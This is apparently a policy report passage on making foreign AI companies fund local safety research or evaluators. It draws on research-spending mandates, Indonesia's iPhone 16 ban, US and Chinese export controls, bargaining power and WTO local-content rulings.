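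Qualcomm's position in 1992 was also unusual because it had an unproven product and few customers, and Korea offered it a national market. A frontier AI company already sells to most of the world. Lee finds that when leading companies refused to share their technology, Korean firms often turned to small specialists. Hyundai, for example, developed its own engine with help from the British engineering firm Ricardo after Mitsubishi refused to transfer its latest engine. A new institute could similarly hire a small independent testing firm that wants a government as a customer, without needing a mandate. The firm could teach its methods but could not give the institute access to a frontier company's unreleased models.

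## Obligations to spend on local research

A national testing laboratory needs income between assessments, which a government could raise by requiring foreign companies to spend a share of their revenue or purchases on local research. Brazil has required this of oil companies and computer makers for decades, and in September 2026 it adopted a similar rule for data centres. Norway bargained for research when it awarded oil licences, and South Africa accepts research spending from foreign companies that will not sell shares to local owners. India requires large companies to spend 2 per cent of their profits on social causes. The Indian rule mostly concerns charity, but it shows how a compulsory minimum can affect companies that already spend more.

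Rules that require companies to spend on local research are the closest precedents for making AI companies fund safety research abroad. Companies usually spent the money, but it is much less clear how much research the rules added.

| Rule | What a company owes | Who may receive the money | Who approves or checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil's oil clause | 1 per cent of gross revenue from the richest fields (0.5 per cent under one type of contract) | Accredited universities and institutes, Brazilian companies, the oil company's own Brazilian laboratories | Oil regulator |
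| Brazil's Informatics Law (2001 version) | Nominally 5 per cent of domestic revenue from tax-favoured products | The company's own laboratories, accredited institutions, a public science fund | Science ministry, after the spending |
| Norway's technology agreements | No fixed rate; each company made an offer | Norwegian institutes, universities and firms | Government, when awarding licences |
| South Africa's equity-equivalent programme | 4 per cent of local revenue a year, or 25 per cent of the local business's value | Projects the company proposes, including its own research centre | Trade minister |
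| India's social spending rule | 2 per cent of average net profit | Social projects, some research, government funds | The company's board, which reports publicly |
| Brazil's ReData | 2 per cent of the value of tax-favoured equipment | Research and educational institutions, public technology funds | Industry and finance ministries |

### Brazil's oil contracts

Brazil opened its oil industry to competition in the late 1990s. According to the *Booklet for Best Practices* (2022) from IBP, the industry's association, some people worried that Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, would become more market-oriented and leave research out of its business plan. The new oil regulator, ANP, therefore wrote a research clause into its contracts. Because the clause was partly meant to prevent a fall in research, even flat spending could count as a success, which makes it hard to judge how much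 research happened because of the clause.

The clause applies to fields with high production or profits. TB Petroleum's *ANP initiates consultation on revision of the technical regulation* gives the rates for the two newer types of contract. The obligation is 1 per cent of gross revenue under production-sharing contracts and 0.5 per cent under "onerous assignment" contracts, through which the state transferred reserves to Petrobras for payment. For a field with gross revenue of R$10 billion a year, the 1 per cent rate comes to R$100 million.

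Under contracts from the early bidding rounds, at least half of this money must go to ANP-accredited institutions (Mayer Brown, *Research, Development and Innovation in the O&G Industry*, 2022). The company can spend the rest at its own Brazilian facilities or at another Brazilian company. Some later contracts reserve 30 to 40 per cent for universities and similar institutions. ANP's research department (ANP) approves, monitors and inspects the spending.

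By 2024 the clause had mobilised more than R$34.4 billion, according to Lopes, Silva Neto and Costa, who also note that few studies have evaluated its effects. Researchers who interviewed 73 people in the oil sector and surveyed 156 project coordinators concluded that the clause had strengthened Petrobras's contribution to technology, involved new organisations and boosted scientific research. They also found that it did little for relations between oil companies and service companies, and that technology-based firms played only a minor part. The project coordinators were judging a scheme that paid for their work, and interviews cannot show what Petrobras would have spent without it. The finding about technology-based firms is more credible because it runs against the interest of people who wanted the scheme to look good.

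ANP's *Nota Técnica 1* reports that internal audits in 2016 and 2022 found the regulator's checks on clause spending unsatisfactory and called for objective criteria and performance indicators to judge the projects' results. So even with a large, long-running programme, the regulator had no good way to tell whether the research was useful. An AI ministry would face the same problem with fewer experts.

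Accreditation keeps out sham research institutes, but it also discourages real ones. ANP's *Nota Técnica 2/2025* (2025) found that red tape discouraged universities and research institutes from participating, and proposed a faster process. Others also want a share of the money. SBPC e ABC's *Nota de alerta* (2026), issued in February by Brazil's main scientific societies, warned that Congress might amend an oil bill to redirect part of the clause money to ANP itself.

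Requiring companies to spend a percentage of revenue on local research works well for oil because the revenue is very large and the oil field cannot move. Suppose a laboratory with 20 evaluators costs $5 million a year. At 1 per cent, AI companies would need to earn $500 million in the country to pay for it. A country where they earn $20 million would get $200,000, which is less than the cost of one evaluator.

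### Brazil's Informatics Law

The Informatics Law of 1991 gives tax relief to companies that make computers, phones and other electronics in Brazil. In return, they must spend part of their revenue from those products on research. Under the version that applied from 2001, a company with R$100 million in eligible sales nominally had to spend R$5 million on research. It could spend R$2.7 million of that on its own projects. At least R$1 million had to go to accredited universities or institutes, R$0.8 million to institutions in poorer regions and R$0.5 million to the national science fund.

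Companies sent the science ministry an annual report and did not need approval for each project. The federal audit court has criticised the ministry for falling years behind in checking these reports, so a company could count ordinary product work as research for years before anyone objected.

Kannebley and Porto (2012) evaluated Brazil's research incentives for the Inter-American Development Bank. They found no clear effect of the Informatics Law on how much companies spent on research, but a general tax break for research raised spending by roughly 7 to 11 per cent. The difference makes sense because the general tax break grew with each extra real spent on research, whereas the Informatics Law required companies to spend a fixed share of sales, so those that had met their quota gained nothing under the law by spending more.

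The research money that companies spent externally had more visible results. It helped sustain institutes such as CESAR in Recife and Eldorado in Campinas, which employ many engineers. But a company could also create the institute it paid, as the electronics manufacturer Flextronics did in Sorocaba. Such an institute may do good work, but it is hardly the kind of outside body the rule intended.

Brazil changed the law after losing a case at the World Trade Organization, and since 2020 companies have earned tax credits based on their research spending. For ordinary products the credit was initially worth R$2.73 for each real spent, up to a cap. This gave companies a strong reason to report research, whether or not it was new, and taxpayers bore the cost. The credit was also meant to reward production in Brazil, so only part of it can fairly be counted as the price of the research.

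### Norway's technology agreements

From the late 1970s, a foreign oil company could improve its chances of getting a Norwegian drilling licence by promising to do research in Norway. Some companies agreed to carry out at least half of the research needed to develop a field there, and others signed looser "goodwill" agreements with Norwegian institutes. The government set no required rate of spending, unlike the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, whose later spending rule led to a treaty dispute. Several companies competed for each of the few good drilling areas, so they had a reason to offer more than a minimum.

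The best-known result concerns pipelines that carry oil, gas and water together. If engineers can predict how the mixture will flow, a company can send it to shore or to a distant platform without separating it first, which saves a lot of money. Esso paid for a large test facility near Trondheim, where the research institute SINTEF ran experiments. The Institute for Energy Technology, near Oslo, used data from the facility to improve OLGA, a computer program that simulates the flow. Oil companies around the world adopted OLGA, and in 2012 the oil services company Schlumberger bought the firm that sold it.

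The agreements seem to have worked partly because the companies wanted the results. Esso was going to build pipelines, so a poor experiment would have hurt its own business. An AI company might care about research into whether its safeguards fail in Norwegian, because a failure would embarrass it, but it would care much less about training evaluators who might publish that failure.

Norway also had strong engineering institutes before any oil company arrived, and the state oil company Statoil had funded early work on OLGA. Norway also taxed oil profits at around 80 per cent and let companies deduct research costs, so the treasury in effect covered most of the cost for a company that was already profitable there. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the research would have happened without the agreements, which ended in the early 1990s as Norway adopted European licensing rules.

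An AI regulator could copy the bargaining only if it had something scarce to award, such as a large government contract or a site with a good electricity supply. Permission to sell a chatbot is not scarce, since a government can give it to every company that asks.

### South Africa's alternative to selling shares

South Africa scores companies on how much they do for black economic participation, including the share of the business that black South Africans own. A company needs a good score to compete for government contracts, and private customers often ask for one. Some multinationals have a worldwide policy of not selling shares in their subsidiaries. The equity-equivalent programme lets them earn the ownership points by investing in approved projects instead. The target is 25 per cent of the value of the South African business, or 4 per cent of its local revenue each year. At 4 per cent,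 a company with R1 billion in local revenue would spend R40 million a year.

In 2015 IBM announced a ten-year programme under the scheme, worth about R700 million. In 2016 it opened a research laboratory in Johannesburg, in a technology district run by the University of the Witwatersrand. IBM described the laboratory as part of its investment programme with the trade department. The laboratory's early projects included software to help the national cancer registry classify pathology reports, which took clerks a long time to do by hand.

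It is less clear that the rule caused the investment. IBM had already opened a research laboratory in Nairobi in 2013 by agreement with the Kenyan government, with no ownership rule to satisfy. It might have expanded to South Africa without the rule, although Johannesburg would then have had to compete with other cities. The researchers were IBM employees, so the country gained skilled jobs and some spillover but no public institution.

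Research is only one of the activities that count under the scheme. Amazon's cloud business, for example, has used it to support small black-owned technology firms. That may well be a better use of the money for South Africa, but a country that wants AI evaluators would have to name them as a target. The scheme's trigger is more useful as a model, because it reaches foreign companies through their customers, including the state, and so can affect a company that needs no licence and has no factory.

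### How to detect relabelled spending

Relabelling means reporting existing or ordinary spending as research. The clearest evidence comes from a Chinese tax scheme, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*. Companies that spent enough on research paid 15 per cent tax on profits instead of 25 per cent. Large companies had to spend at least 3 per cent of sales, and smaller ones a larger share.

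Far more companies reported research spending just above the 3 per cent threshold than just below it. If they had set their budgets without regard to the rule, about as many would have spent 2.9 per cent as 3.1 per cent. Companies therefore responded to the rule, but they could have done so by hiring scientists or by relabelling other costs as research. Chen and colleagues looked at other administrative costs, which sit next to research in Chinese accounts, and found that they dropped abruptly at the same threshold. Hiring scientists would not suddenly reduce a company's need for office administration at 3 per cent, so accountants probably moved some costs from one line to the other. Chen and colleagues estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2 per cent of reported research.

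The result is mildly encouraging because it implies that about three-quarters of the reported research was real. But the Chinese companies were seeking a tax cut, and a company that is required to spend on research without such a reward has less to gain from doing it properly.

The method also needs thousands of companies, and a government would have only a handful of frontier AI companies to compare, so it would have to look at each one separately. The simplest check is a baseline that lists the safety staff and projects the company had in the country before the rule. Companies that knew the rule was coming would have a reason to keep the baseline low, so officials should use a date before the rule was announced.

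A baseline does not show whether a company's new hires are doing research or ordinary product work, so someone has to read the projects. This step failed in Brazil's car programme, where companies reported small changes to a chassis as research. An outside panel from an established AI security institute could probably review the projects of a few companies at low cost.

### When the minimum becomes the target

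From April 2014, India's Companies Act of 2013 required large companies to spend at least 2 per cent of their average net profit on social causes such as education and health. At first, a company that spent less only had to explain why. Since 2021 it has had to move unspent money into a special account or a government fund.

*The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2018) found that companies that had been spending less than 2 per cent spent more, as the government intended, but large companies that had been spending more than 2 per cent cut back. Rajgopal and Tantri (2023) also found that companies with voluntary programmes reduced them after the rule, and that they spent more on advertising. They argue that customers had seen voluntary spending as a good sign about a company, but that it no longer set a company apart once everyone had to spend, so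 companies turned to advertising to improve their reputations.

Total spending probably still rose, because many more companies were below the minimum than above it. AI is different, because there are few companies and some of them already do a lot. To illustrate the risk, suppose three companies each earn $100 million in revenue in a country that then requires them to spend 2 per cent of it on local safety research.

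| Company | Real spending before | Reported spending after | Relabelled | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | $2 million | $0.5 million | +$1.5 million |
| B | $2 million | $2 million | None | None |
| C | $5 million | $3 million | None | −$2 million |

Every company complies, and the ministry can report $7 million of safety research, but the country has $0.5 million less of it than before. Company C affects the result most, though it is the company a government would least expect to cause a problem.

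Company C's cut is an assumption and may be wrong. A company that does safety research because it needs the results will not stop when a law sets a minimum below what it already spends. The companies most likely to cut back are those that spend to improve their reputation or their relations with governments, as Anthropic may partly be doing in Singapore. A government could reduce the risk by giving credit only for spending above each company's baseline, although this would punish the companies that started early.

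### In-house, university or public fund

The Informatics Law divided each company's required research spending between its own projects, approved institutions and a public fund, so it could have been ideal for comparing the three. But nobody seems to have separated the results, and the evidence on each approach comes from different countries and industries.

In-house spending has the weakest record. It made up more than half of the obligation under the Informatics Law, which produced no clear increase in research, and officials could not tell what carmakers were actually doing under Inovar-Auto. An approved laboratory with an address, like IBM's, is much harder to fake than a share of an engineer's time. In-house work also has an advantage for AI, because local staff work next to people who know the model and may test versions that no university would see.

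Payments to approved universities are harder to fake because the money has to leave the company. Norway's agreements and Brazil's oil clause both left institutes with better equipment and more experienced staff, although there is no good estimate of what would have happened without them. Companies can still use a weaker form of relabelling, in which they replace an existing university contract with a compulsory one. The government can also cut its own grant when the company's money arrives. For AI, the university's bigger problem would be that money does not give it access to unreleased models. It would also have a reason to avoid upsetting the company if the company could choose a different university the next year.

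A company that must pay into a public fund cannot pass off other spending as research or choose a friendly laboratory to receive the money. However, the government may withhold the money or spend it on something else. Brazil withheld much of its national science fund for years to meet budget targets, until Congress banned the practice in 2021. Brazil also requires electricity companies to pay for research, and around the same time it used unspent money from that scheme to hold down power bills.

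On this evidence, funding an approved outside institution is the safest way to build lasting local skill, provided the company cannot choose the recipient each year. A public fund would suit a country whose government has a record of leaving such funds alone. The case for in-house spending depends almost entirely on whether local staff would get real access to models.

### ReData

Brazil's ReData regime suspends federal taxes on servers and other equipment for data centres, including those that train and run AI models. The government introduced it as a temporary measure in September 2025, but Congress let it lapse. The lower house passed a replacement bill in February 2026, the Senate approved it on September 1 and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed it on September 15 as Law 15.504.

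A company that uses the tax break must invest an amount equal to 2 per cent of the equipment's value in Brazil, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Nova lei cria incentivo fiscal para instalação de datacenters no Brasil*. At least 40 per cent of that investment must go to digital-economy projects in the poorer North, Northeast and Centre-West. For data centres built in those regions, the required investment can fall from 2 to 1.6 per cent. The company must also direct at least 10 per cent of the computing services it provides using the equipment to the Brazilian market. It can instead supply research institutions or the government, or spend a further 10 per cent of the equipment's value on research.

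A company that buys R$1 billion of equipment must spend R$20 million on local research, including at least R$8 million in poorer regions. It can spend another R$100 million instead of selling a tenth of its data centre's services to Brazilian customers, but few companies will probably do so, because those sales should earn money.

The 2025 version of ReData required companies to work with a partner. Mayer Brown's *PM 1,318* (2025) lists research institutions, Brazilian educational bodies, public companies that manage technology funds and certain non-profit organisations with government contracts. ReData therefore mostly avoids pure in-house spending, the design with the weakest record. Its 2025 penalties were also much stronger than those in India's offset contracts. According to *Brazil*, a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie, a company in breach would lose the tax benefits, pay the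 suspended taxes with fines and interest, and face a two-year ban. If the suspended taxes came to a quarter of the equipment's price, breaking a R$20 million research duty would cost at least R$250 million, so almost any company would rather fund the research.

The country would still get little research for the tax it gives up. Startupi's *Redata* (2026) reports an official estimate of R$5.2 billion in lost revenue for 2026. If taxes are again a quarter of the price, that implies R$20.8 billion of equipment and R$416 million of research, or R$8 of research for every R$100 of tax given up. The comparison is a little harsh because the main aim is to attract data centres. But a government that mainly wanted research could buy far more of it by collecting the tax and spending it on research.

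Even that sum may not appear. On November 24, 2026, no data centre could yet use the regime because Lula had not issued the decree to put it into operation, according to The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's data center tax break is stuck in Brasília* (2026). Jornal de Brasília's *Discussão sobre gás natural atrasa benefícios fiscais para data centers* (2026) blamed a dispute between ministries over energy sources, particularly natural gas. The most valuable tax suspensions expire on December 31. The industry ministry had warned before the signing that a tax reform due in January 2027 would restrict the benefits, Ghirotto, Pupo and Fafá (2026) reported in *Antes de sanção, MDIC avisou que Redata teria efeitos limitados*. Estimated lost revenue falls to R$1 billion for 2027.

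When a research obligation is tied to tax relief, it shrinks along with the benefit, and a company that gets no tax break has no obligation. An AI mandate built the same way would have the same weakness. ReData also puts the obligation on whoever buys the servers, so a frontier AI company that rents computing power from a Brazilian data centre, or serves Brazilian customers from Texas, does not have to fund any research.

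The regime gives no priority to safety research. A university could presumably propose a project to test models in Portuguese, and a data-centre operator could pay for it as part of its 2 per cent. But the operator would have no particular reason to choose that project over one on cooling systems, which might lower its electricity bill.

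## When the company or its home government refuses

Brazil's data-centre rule binds only companies that want a tax break. A government can cover more companies by making local funding or training a condition of selling in the country, but a company may then leave, or its home government may forbid it to share what the rule requires. When Indonesia banned the newest iPhone under such a rule, Apple stayed and paid more. South Korea had a willing American supplier, but the US government blocked four of the technologies South Korea wanted.

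### Indonesia and the iPhone 16

Smartphones sold in Indonesia must meet a local-content requirement (TKDN). Press reports usually put the minimum at 40 per cent, but Palaon, of the Lowy Institute, gives 35 per cent for 4G and 5G phones since 2021. Samsung and Xiaomi comply by making phones in Indonesia. Companies can also take an "innovation" route, in which the industry ministry converts spending on research or training into a percentage of local content, so a phone with no Indonesian parts can qualify.

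Apple took the innovation route, opening academies that teach people to write apps, starting in 2018, instead of building a factory. It promised to invest 1.7 trillion rupiah but had invested only 1.5 trillion, about $95 million, by October 2024 (Jiao, 2024, *Apple blocked from selling iPhone 16 models in Indonesia*). The ministry said Apple had admitted that it still owed about $10 million, due in June 2023 (Antara News, *Kemenperin*).

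On October 25, 2024, the ministry announced that Apple could not sell the iPhone 16, though older models stayed on sale. The ban was easy to enforce because an imported phone needs a local-content certificate before it can get a telecoms certificate and an import registration. About 9,000 iPhone 16s came in for personal use, carried by travellers or sent by post, a tiny number in a country with more than 350 million active phones.

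Apple offered $100 million in November. Fortune (2024) reported that the industry minister, Agus Gumiwang Kartasasmita, called for a "fair resolution", although he described the old shortfall as "so small". He wanted more academies, a separate research facility and orders for Indonesian suppliers, according to Rizal of the magazine InfoKomputer. The ministry had already identified 17 Indonesian companies that it thought could make parts for Apple.

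In January 2025 the investment minister said that Apple would spend $1 billion on a factory for AirTags, small tracking devices, on the island of Batam. Agus kept the ban because an AirTag is an accessory and not part of a phone, so the factory would not raise the phone's score (Fortune's *Indonesia keeps its iPhone 16 sales ban* (2025)). An Indonesian market analyst told DW, the German broadcaster, that locally made chargers, cables and even packaging and manuals would have raised it.

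The ministry also checked Apple's $1 billion investment figure and arrived at $200 million, counting only land, buildings and machinery. Apple had included the value of future exports and the cost of raw materials. Questioning what an investment is worth, as the Indonesian officials did, is a more useful check than rejecting offset claims over missing shipping bills, as India's accountants did.

Apple and Indonesia reached an agreement on February 26, 2025. Apple pledged $160 million in cash under a plan running to 2028, and its supplier Luxshare was to build the AirTag plant for $150 million, according to BenarNews' *Apple strikes deal with Indonesia, secures future market access for iPhones*. Indonesian companies would supply AirTag batteries and the mesh fabric for a headphone model. Apple also promised a research centre that would work with 15 universities. By March 7 the ministry had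 issued 20 local-content certificates, including those for the iPhone 16, so Apple regained its market before it had built anything new (iTiger's *Apple Pledges Indonesian Research Center Following TKDN Certificate Issuance* (2025)).

Rizal's headline gives Apple's yearly profit in Indonesia as 30 trillion rupiah, about $1.9 billion, though that looks more like sales. If so, the $160 million is roughly 2 per cent of four years' revenue. Apple had other reasons to stay. Its sales in Southeast Asia were small, but analysts told Fortune (2024) that it needed the region for future growth. The ban also left the market for new phones to rivals that had already complied. Only 12 per cent of Indonesian smartphones ran Apple's software, so Apple's departure would have had little effect on most customers.

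### What Indonesians learned

By March 2025 more than 2,500 people had completed the academies' courses, and 90 per cent of graduates had found work, according to Apple (2025). The nine-month programme covers basic coding, design and marketing, with some AI. If the whole 1.5 trillion rupiah went on these graduates, the spending comes to about $38,000 each, but some of it presumably paid for buildings and equipment that later classes will use. Apple gives no comparison group for the employment figure, and the academies admit motivated applicants, many of whom would have found jobs anyway.

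The 2025 agreement added more teaching. In April 2026 Apple opened a fifth academy and a developer institute in Jakarta. By then, nearly 200 people had attended the specialised institutes (VOI's *Apple Academy Officially Operates in Jakarta*). The institutes teach subjects such as machine learning and game development. The government expects the academies and institutes to take almost 1,000 students a year.

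Evidence of the research centre is harder to find. Agus had asked for a centre separate from the academies, but Investortrust's *Demi Bisa Jual Iphone 16 di Indonesia, Apple Pilih Bangun R&D Center* (2025) listed the commitment as an academy, a software institute and an academy for professional developers. VOI's report of the Jakarta opening describes courses but no laboratory. Apple also appointed the third party that monitors the agreement, so the ministry may not hear much about how the academies differ from the centre it requested.

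The rule may also have caused only part of this. Apple runs similar academies in Naples and Detroit without any local-content rule. According to Antara News (2025), the AirTag plant was still under construction in September 2025, was due to finish in early 2026 and was expected to create up to 2,000 jobs. An earlier report in DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, expected about 1,000. Another Apple supplier, Pegatron, already had a plant in Batam. American tariffs on China were also pushing other manufacturers to Batam, including a Chinese company that makes toys for Disney (The Business Times' *Trump trade war puts Indonesia's Batam on global factory map* (2026)). The ban probably sped up the AirTag plant, but Luxshare might have come without it.

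Indonesia gained several thousand people who can write apps, mostly for Apple's devices. The skill is useful, but Apple wanted Indonesians to have it because more apps make iPhones more attractive. An AI company under a similar rule would prefer to teach people to build products on its model, so a government that wants evaluators would have to exclude ordinary developer training from the credits.

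The Indonesian rule does have one feature worth copying. Each new phone needs its own certificate, so the ministry regains its leverage every year, whereas India's defence ministry lost most of its leverage once the aircraft had arrived. The iPhone 18 Pro had its 40 per cent certificate by mid-September 2026, according to CNN Indonesia's *Kantongi TKDN, Kapan iPhone Duo hingga 18 Pro Max Rilis di Indonesia?* (2026), although Indonesia had by then promised to exempt American companies from its local-content rules. It went on sale there in October. AI companies release models more often than Apple releases phones, so a permit for each major model would give a government even more chances to check whether the company had kept its promises.

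### When the home government says no

In 2014 South Korea agreed to buy 40 F-35 fighters from Lockheed Martin. As an offset, Lockheed promised to help with 25 technologies for the fighter South Korea was planning, then called the KF-X and now the KF-21. In April 2015 the US government refused export licences for four of them, which were for integrating an advanced radar, an infrared sensor for finding other aircraft, a targeting pod and a radio-frequency jammer into the aircraft. The South Korean defence minister raised the matter in Washington that October, and the US defence secretary refused again.

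South Korea then developed the four systems itself. Its Agency for Defense Development led the radar work with the Korean company Hanwha, which unveiled a prototype in 2020. An Israeli company, Elta, helped test the early hardware. Hanwha also worked on the infrared sensor and the targeting pod, and another Korean company, LIG Nex1, worked on the jammer.

Korean engineers may have learned more from the refusal than they would have from the promised help, but they could respond this way only because they had years of radar research behind them and a government willing to pay. South Korea still depends partly on the United States, which has a say in KF-21 exports because the aircraft uses American-designed engines. Indonesia joined the project as a junior partner in return for technology, fell behind on its payments, and in 2025 settled for a much smaller contribution and less technology. Countries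 that depend on another country's exporter may have to wait behind many other customers.

The US government can also block access to AI models. In June 2026, citing national security and cybersecurity, it required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone, according to *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an opinion article in Fast Company Middle East.

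Because the staff of a foreign safety institute are foreign nationals, a company could not let them test the model if such an order made no exception for them, whatever local law required. Washington might well exempt close allies, but a country without a security relationship with the United States would have no reason to expect an exemption. The order's effects were temporary, and US policy has been inconsistent. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

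China has moved in the same direction. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Already public technology would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. Until the list is final, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

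The Chinese draft would interfere with a mandate more than with ordinary trade. A Chinese company could keep selling a chatbot in Jakarta, but it might need a licence to install a restricted model on an Indonesian institute's own servers, the kind of access evaluators want most. Money and general training are much less likely to run into export controls in either country. A mandate limited to those would be safer, but a country can get them without a mandate.

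### AI products that companies held back

Companies have often delayed AI products because of a market's rules, mostly in Europe and mostly over privacy or competition law.

| Product and market | Rule at issue | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Privacy | OpenAI blocked Italian users after an order from the regulator and returned about four weeks later with changes |
| Google's Bard in the EU, 2023 | Privacy | Launch about two months after most other countries |
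| Meta's AI tools in Brazil, 2024 | Privacy | Meta suspended them in July; the regulator lifted its order at the end of August |
| Meta's AI assistant in the EU, 2024–25 | Privacy | Delay of about nine months, then a limited version |
| Apple's AI features on iPhones in the EU, 2024–25 | Competition | Launch about five months after the United States |
| Meta's Llama models that process images, EU, from 2024 | Meta cited unpredictable regulation | The licence excluded people and companies based in the EU |

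Most of these products arrived in the end, so a threat to withhold one is often an opening position in a negotiation. But companies have strong reasons to return to the EU, which has about 450 million people, many of them rich, and none of the rules required a company to fund research or train anyone. A company can also stay in a market but sell only its old model there, as Apple did when it kept selling older iPhones in Indonesia. Customers might barely mind for a few months, but local evaluators would have only the old model to test.

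A Canadian law that required large platforms to pay news publishers for links to their work is a better guide to how companies respond to demands for money. Meta responded in August 2023 by removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada, while Google agreed that November to pay C$100 million a year. Meta could drop news without losing many users, but Google's search engine would have been noticeably worse without it. An AI company could not escape a safety mandate by dropping one part of its service, so it would have to comply, hold back its models or leave.

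Smaller countries can win concessions that are easy for a company to make. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, after people used it to make sexualised images of real people. Both lifted their blocks within weeks, after xAI promised safeguards. The company could meet that demand with little effort, and it was under pressure over the same images in much larger markets.

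### What fixes a country's bargaining power

A company will accept a mandate if leaving would cost it more. In simple terms, it stays if

P > C + F

P is the profit the company would lose by leaving, C is the cost of meeting the demand, and F is the cost of meeting similar demands from countries that copy the first. The invented figures below assume that profit is 40 per cent of revenue, that the government wants a $5 million laboratory each year, and that ten other governments then ask for the same.

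| Per year | Large market | Small market |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue there | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Profit lost by leaving (P) | $400 million | $8 million |
| Cost of the laboratory (C) | $5 million | $5 million |
| Cost of ten copies (F) | $50 million | $50 million |
| Gain from staying | $345 million | –$47 million |

Looking at the small market alone, the company would stay, because $8 million is more than $5 million. It leaves because it fears that other countries will copy the demand. They may be less likely to copy a small country than India, so the table may overstate F. The small country can also ask for less. If it wanted $500,000 worth of placements and testing time, and ten others copied it, the total would be $5.5 million, and the company would stay.

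A company that leaves loses its customers to any competitor that accepts the terms, and it may never win them back. Samsung and the Chinese phone makers had already complied in Indonesia, which weakened Apple's bargaining position. The leading frontier companies also compete hard, and one of them might comply to win government contracts. However, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are all American, so if Washington objected to a mandate, it could pressure all three at once, and the only rivals left would be Chinese.

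Open-weight models give the country a fallback if the company leaves. This makes the government's threat more believable, although the company loses just as much by leaving. Nobody can switch off a model that a country has already downloaded. SAIIA's *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, an opinion article from a South African research institute, gives this as the reason Malaysia built its national AI programme on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Singapore chose Alibaba's Qwen over Meta's Llama.

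The fallback has limits, as SAIIA notes. Chinese companies have begun to hold back their best systems, and a downloaded model still runs on someone else's chips. China's draft controls could make the newest models harder to get, although the easier licences for open-source exports suggest that Beijing wants those exports to continue. An institute can study open-weight models, but this cannot replace testing an American company's model before its release.

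Indonesia could stop new iPhones at customs, but a government that wanted to keep out a chatbot would have to block websites and payments, and many users would get around the block. A government can more easily control what businesses and public agencies use, so the threat of a ban is strongest against a company that earns its money from those customers.

India is the obvious large market, and OpenAI has called it its second-largest by number of users. Most of those users pay little or nothing, so companies have less profit at stake than India's population suggests. As with Apple in Indonesia, future growth matters more than current profit. India could probably get frontier companies to pay for a laboratory or take in Indian staff, especially if it made this a condition of government contracts. It would be much less likely to get the weights of an unreleased model, since a company would fear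 leaks and Washington could refuse an export licence, as it did with the Korean radar.

New Zealand, with about five million people, could ask for little. A better plan might be to ask Australia to include New Zealand staff in the evaluations that its planned law will require, since companies will have to satisfy the Australian regulator anyway. A poor country without such a neighbour could try to bargain in a group. SAIIA thinks this is realistic for the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, India, China and South Africa, even though their rules differ too much for a common rulebook. But China has its own AI companies to protect, so a group of countries that all need evaluators might find it easier to agree on what to ask for.

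## What WTO rulings forbid and permit

Indonesia won Apple's investment by keeping the iPhone 16 off the market. The World Trade Organization (WTO) had ruled against similar Indonesian rules for cars in 1998, but no WTO panel has ruled on the phone rules. Companies cannot bring WTO cases, so Apple would have needed the US government to complain. A mandate can therefore break trade rules for years and still get results. A government designing an AI mandate would probably still want to avoid a complaint, and past disputes show fairly clearly what provokes one. WTO panels have repeatedly ruled against governments that favour local goods, but they have never ruled on a duty to train AI evaluators or fund safety research.

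### Rules for goods

The WTO's rules on goods bind every member. Article III:4 of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) requires a government to treat imported products no less favourably than similar domestic ones in its rules on sale, purchase and use, a principle called "national treatment". The agreement on trade-related investment measures (TRIMs) applies the same principle to conditions on investors. According to METI, Japan's industry ministry, the agreement's list of forbidden conditions includes local-content requirements and rules that make a company balance its imports with exports. These conditions are forbidden even when voluntary if a company must meet them to get an advantage such as a tax break.

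The list does not include technology transfer, research spending or training. During the negotiations that created the WTO, the United States also wanted to restrict technology-transfer requirements, but developing countries resisted.

Governments lost all six of the main disputes over local content.

| Dispute | Measure | Finding | What the losing state did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, cars, 1998 (DS54, 55, 59, 64) | Tax and duty relief for cars with enough local parts | Breach of GATT and TRIMs; subsidies that harmed European carmakers | Ended the national car programme in 1998 and issued a new car policy in June 1999 |
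| Canada, cars, 2000 (DS139, 142) | Duty-free imports for certain carmakers that produced enough in Canada | Breach of GATT and the services agreement; a prohibited export subsidy | Ended the exemption in February 2001 |
| India, cars, 2001 (DS146, 175) | Import licences for car kits in return for local content and exports | Breach of GATT | Dropped the local-content condition in 2001 and the export condition in 2002 |
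| Canada, renewable energy, 2013 (DS412, 426) | Ontario's guaranteed prices for wind and solar power from projects with enough local content | Breach of GATT and TRIMs | Ontario lowered the requirement, then dropped it for new contracts |
| India, solar cells, 2016 (DS456) | Government power contracts for developers that used Indian cells | Breach of GATT and TRIMs | Announced compliance in 2017, which the United States disputed; settled in 2023 |
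| Brazil, taxes, 2018 (DS472, 497) | Tax relief for cars and electronics made in Brazil | Breach of GATT and TRIMs; some relief also a prohibited subsidy | Rewrote the Informatics Law; Inovar-Auto had already expired |

Indonesia's national car programme mainly helped a company run by President Suharto's son, which imported cars from its South Korean partner, Kia. The WTO's *Indonesia* (2021), a summary of the case, notes that these Korean imports received tax and duty exemptions that similar cars from other countries did not. Indonesia therefore discriminated between foreign countries as well as against imports. An AI mandate could discriminate in the same way if it exempted one company because that company had promised to build a data centre.

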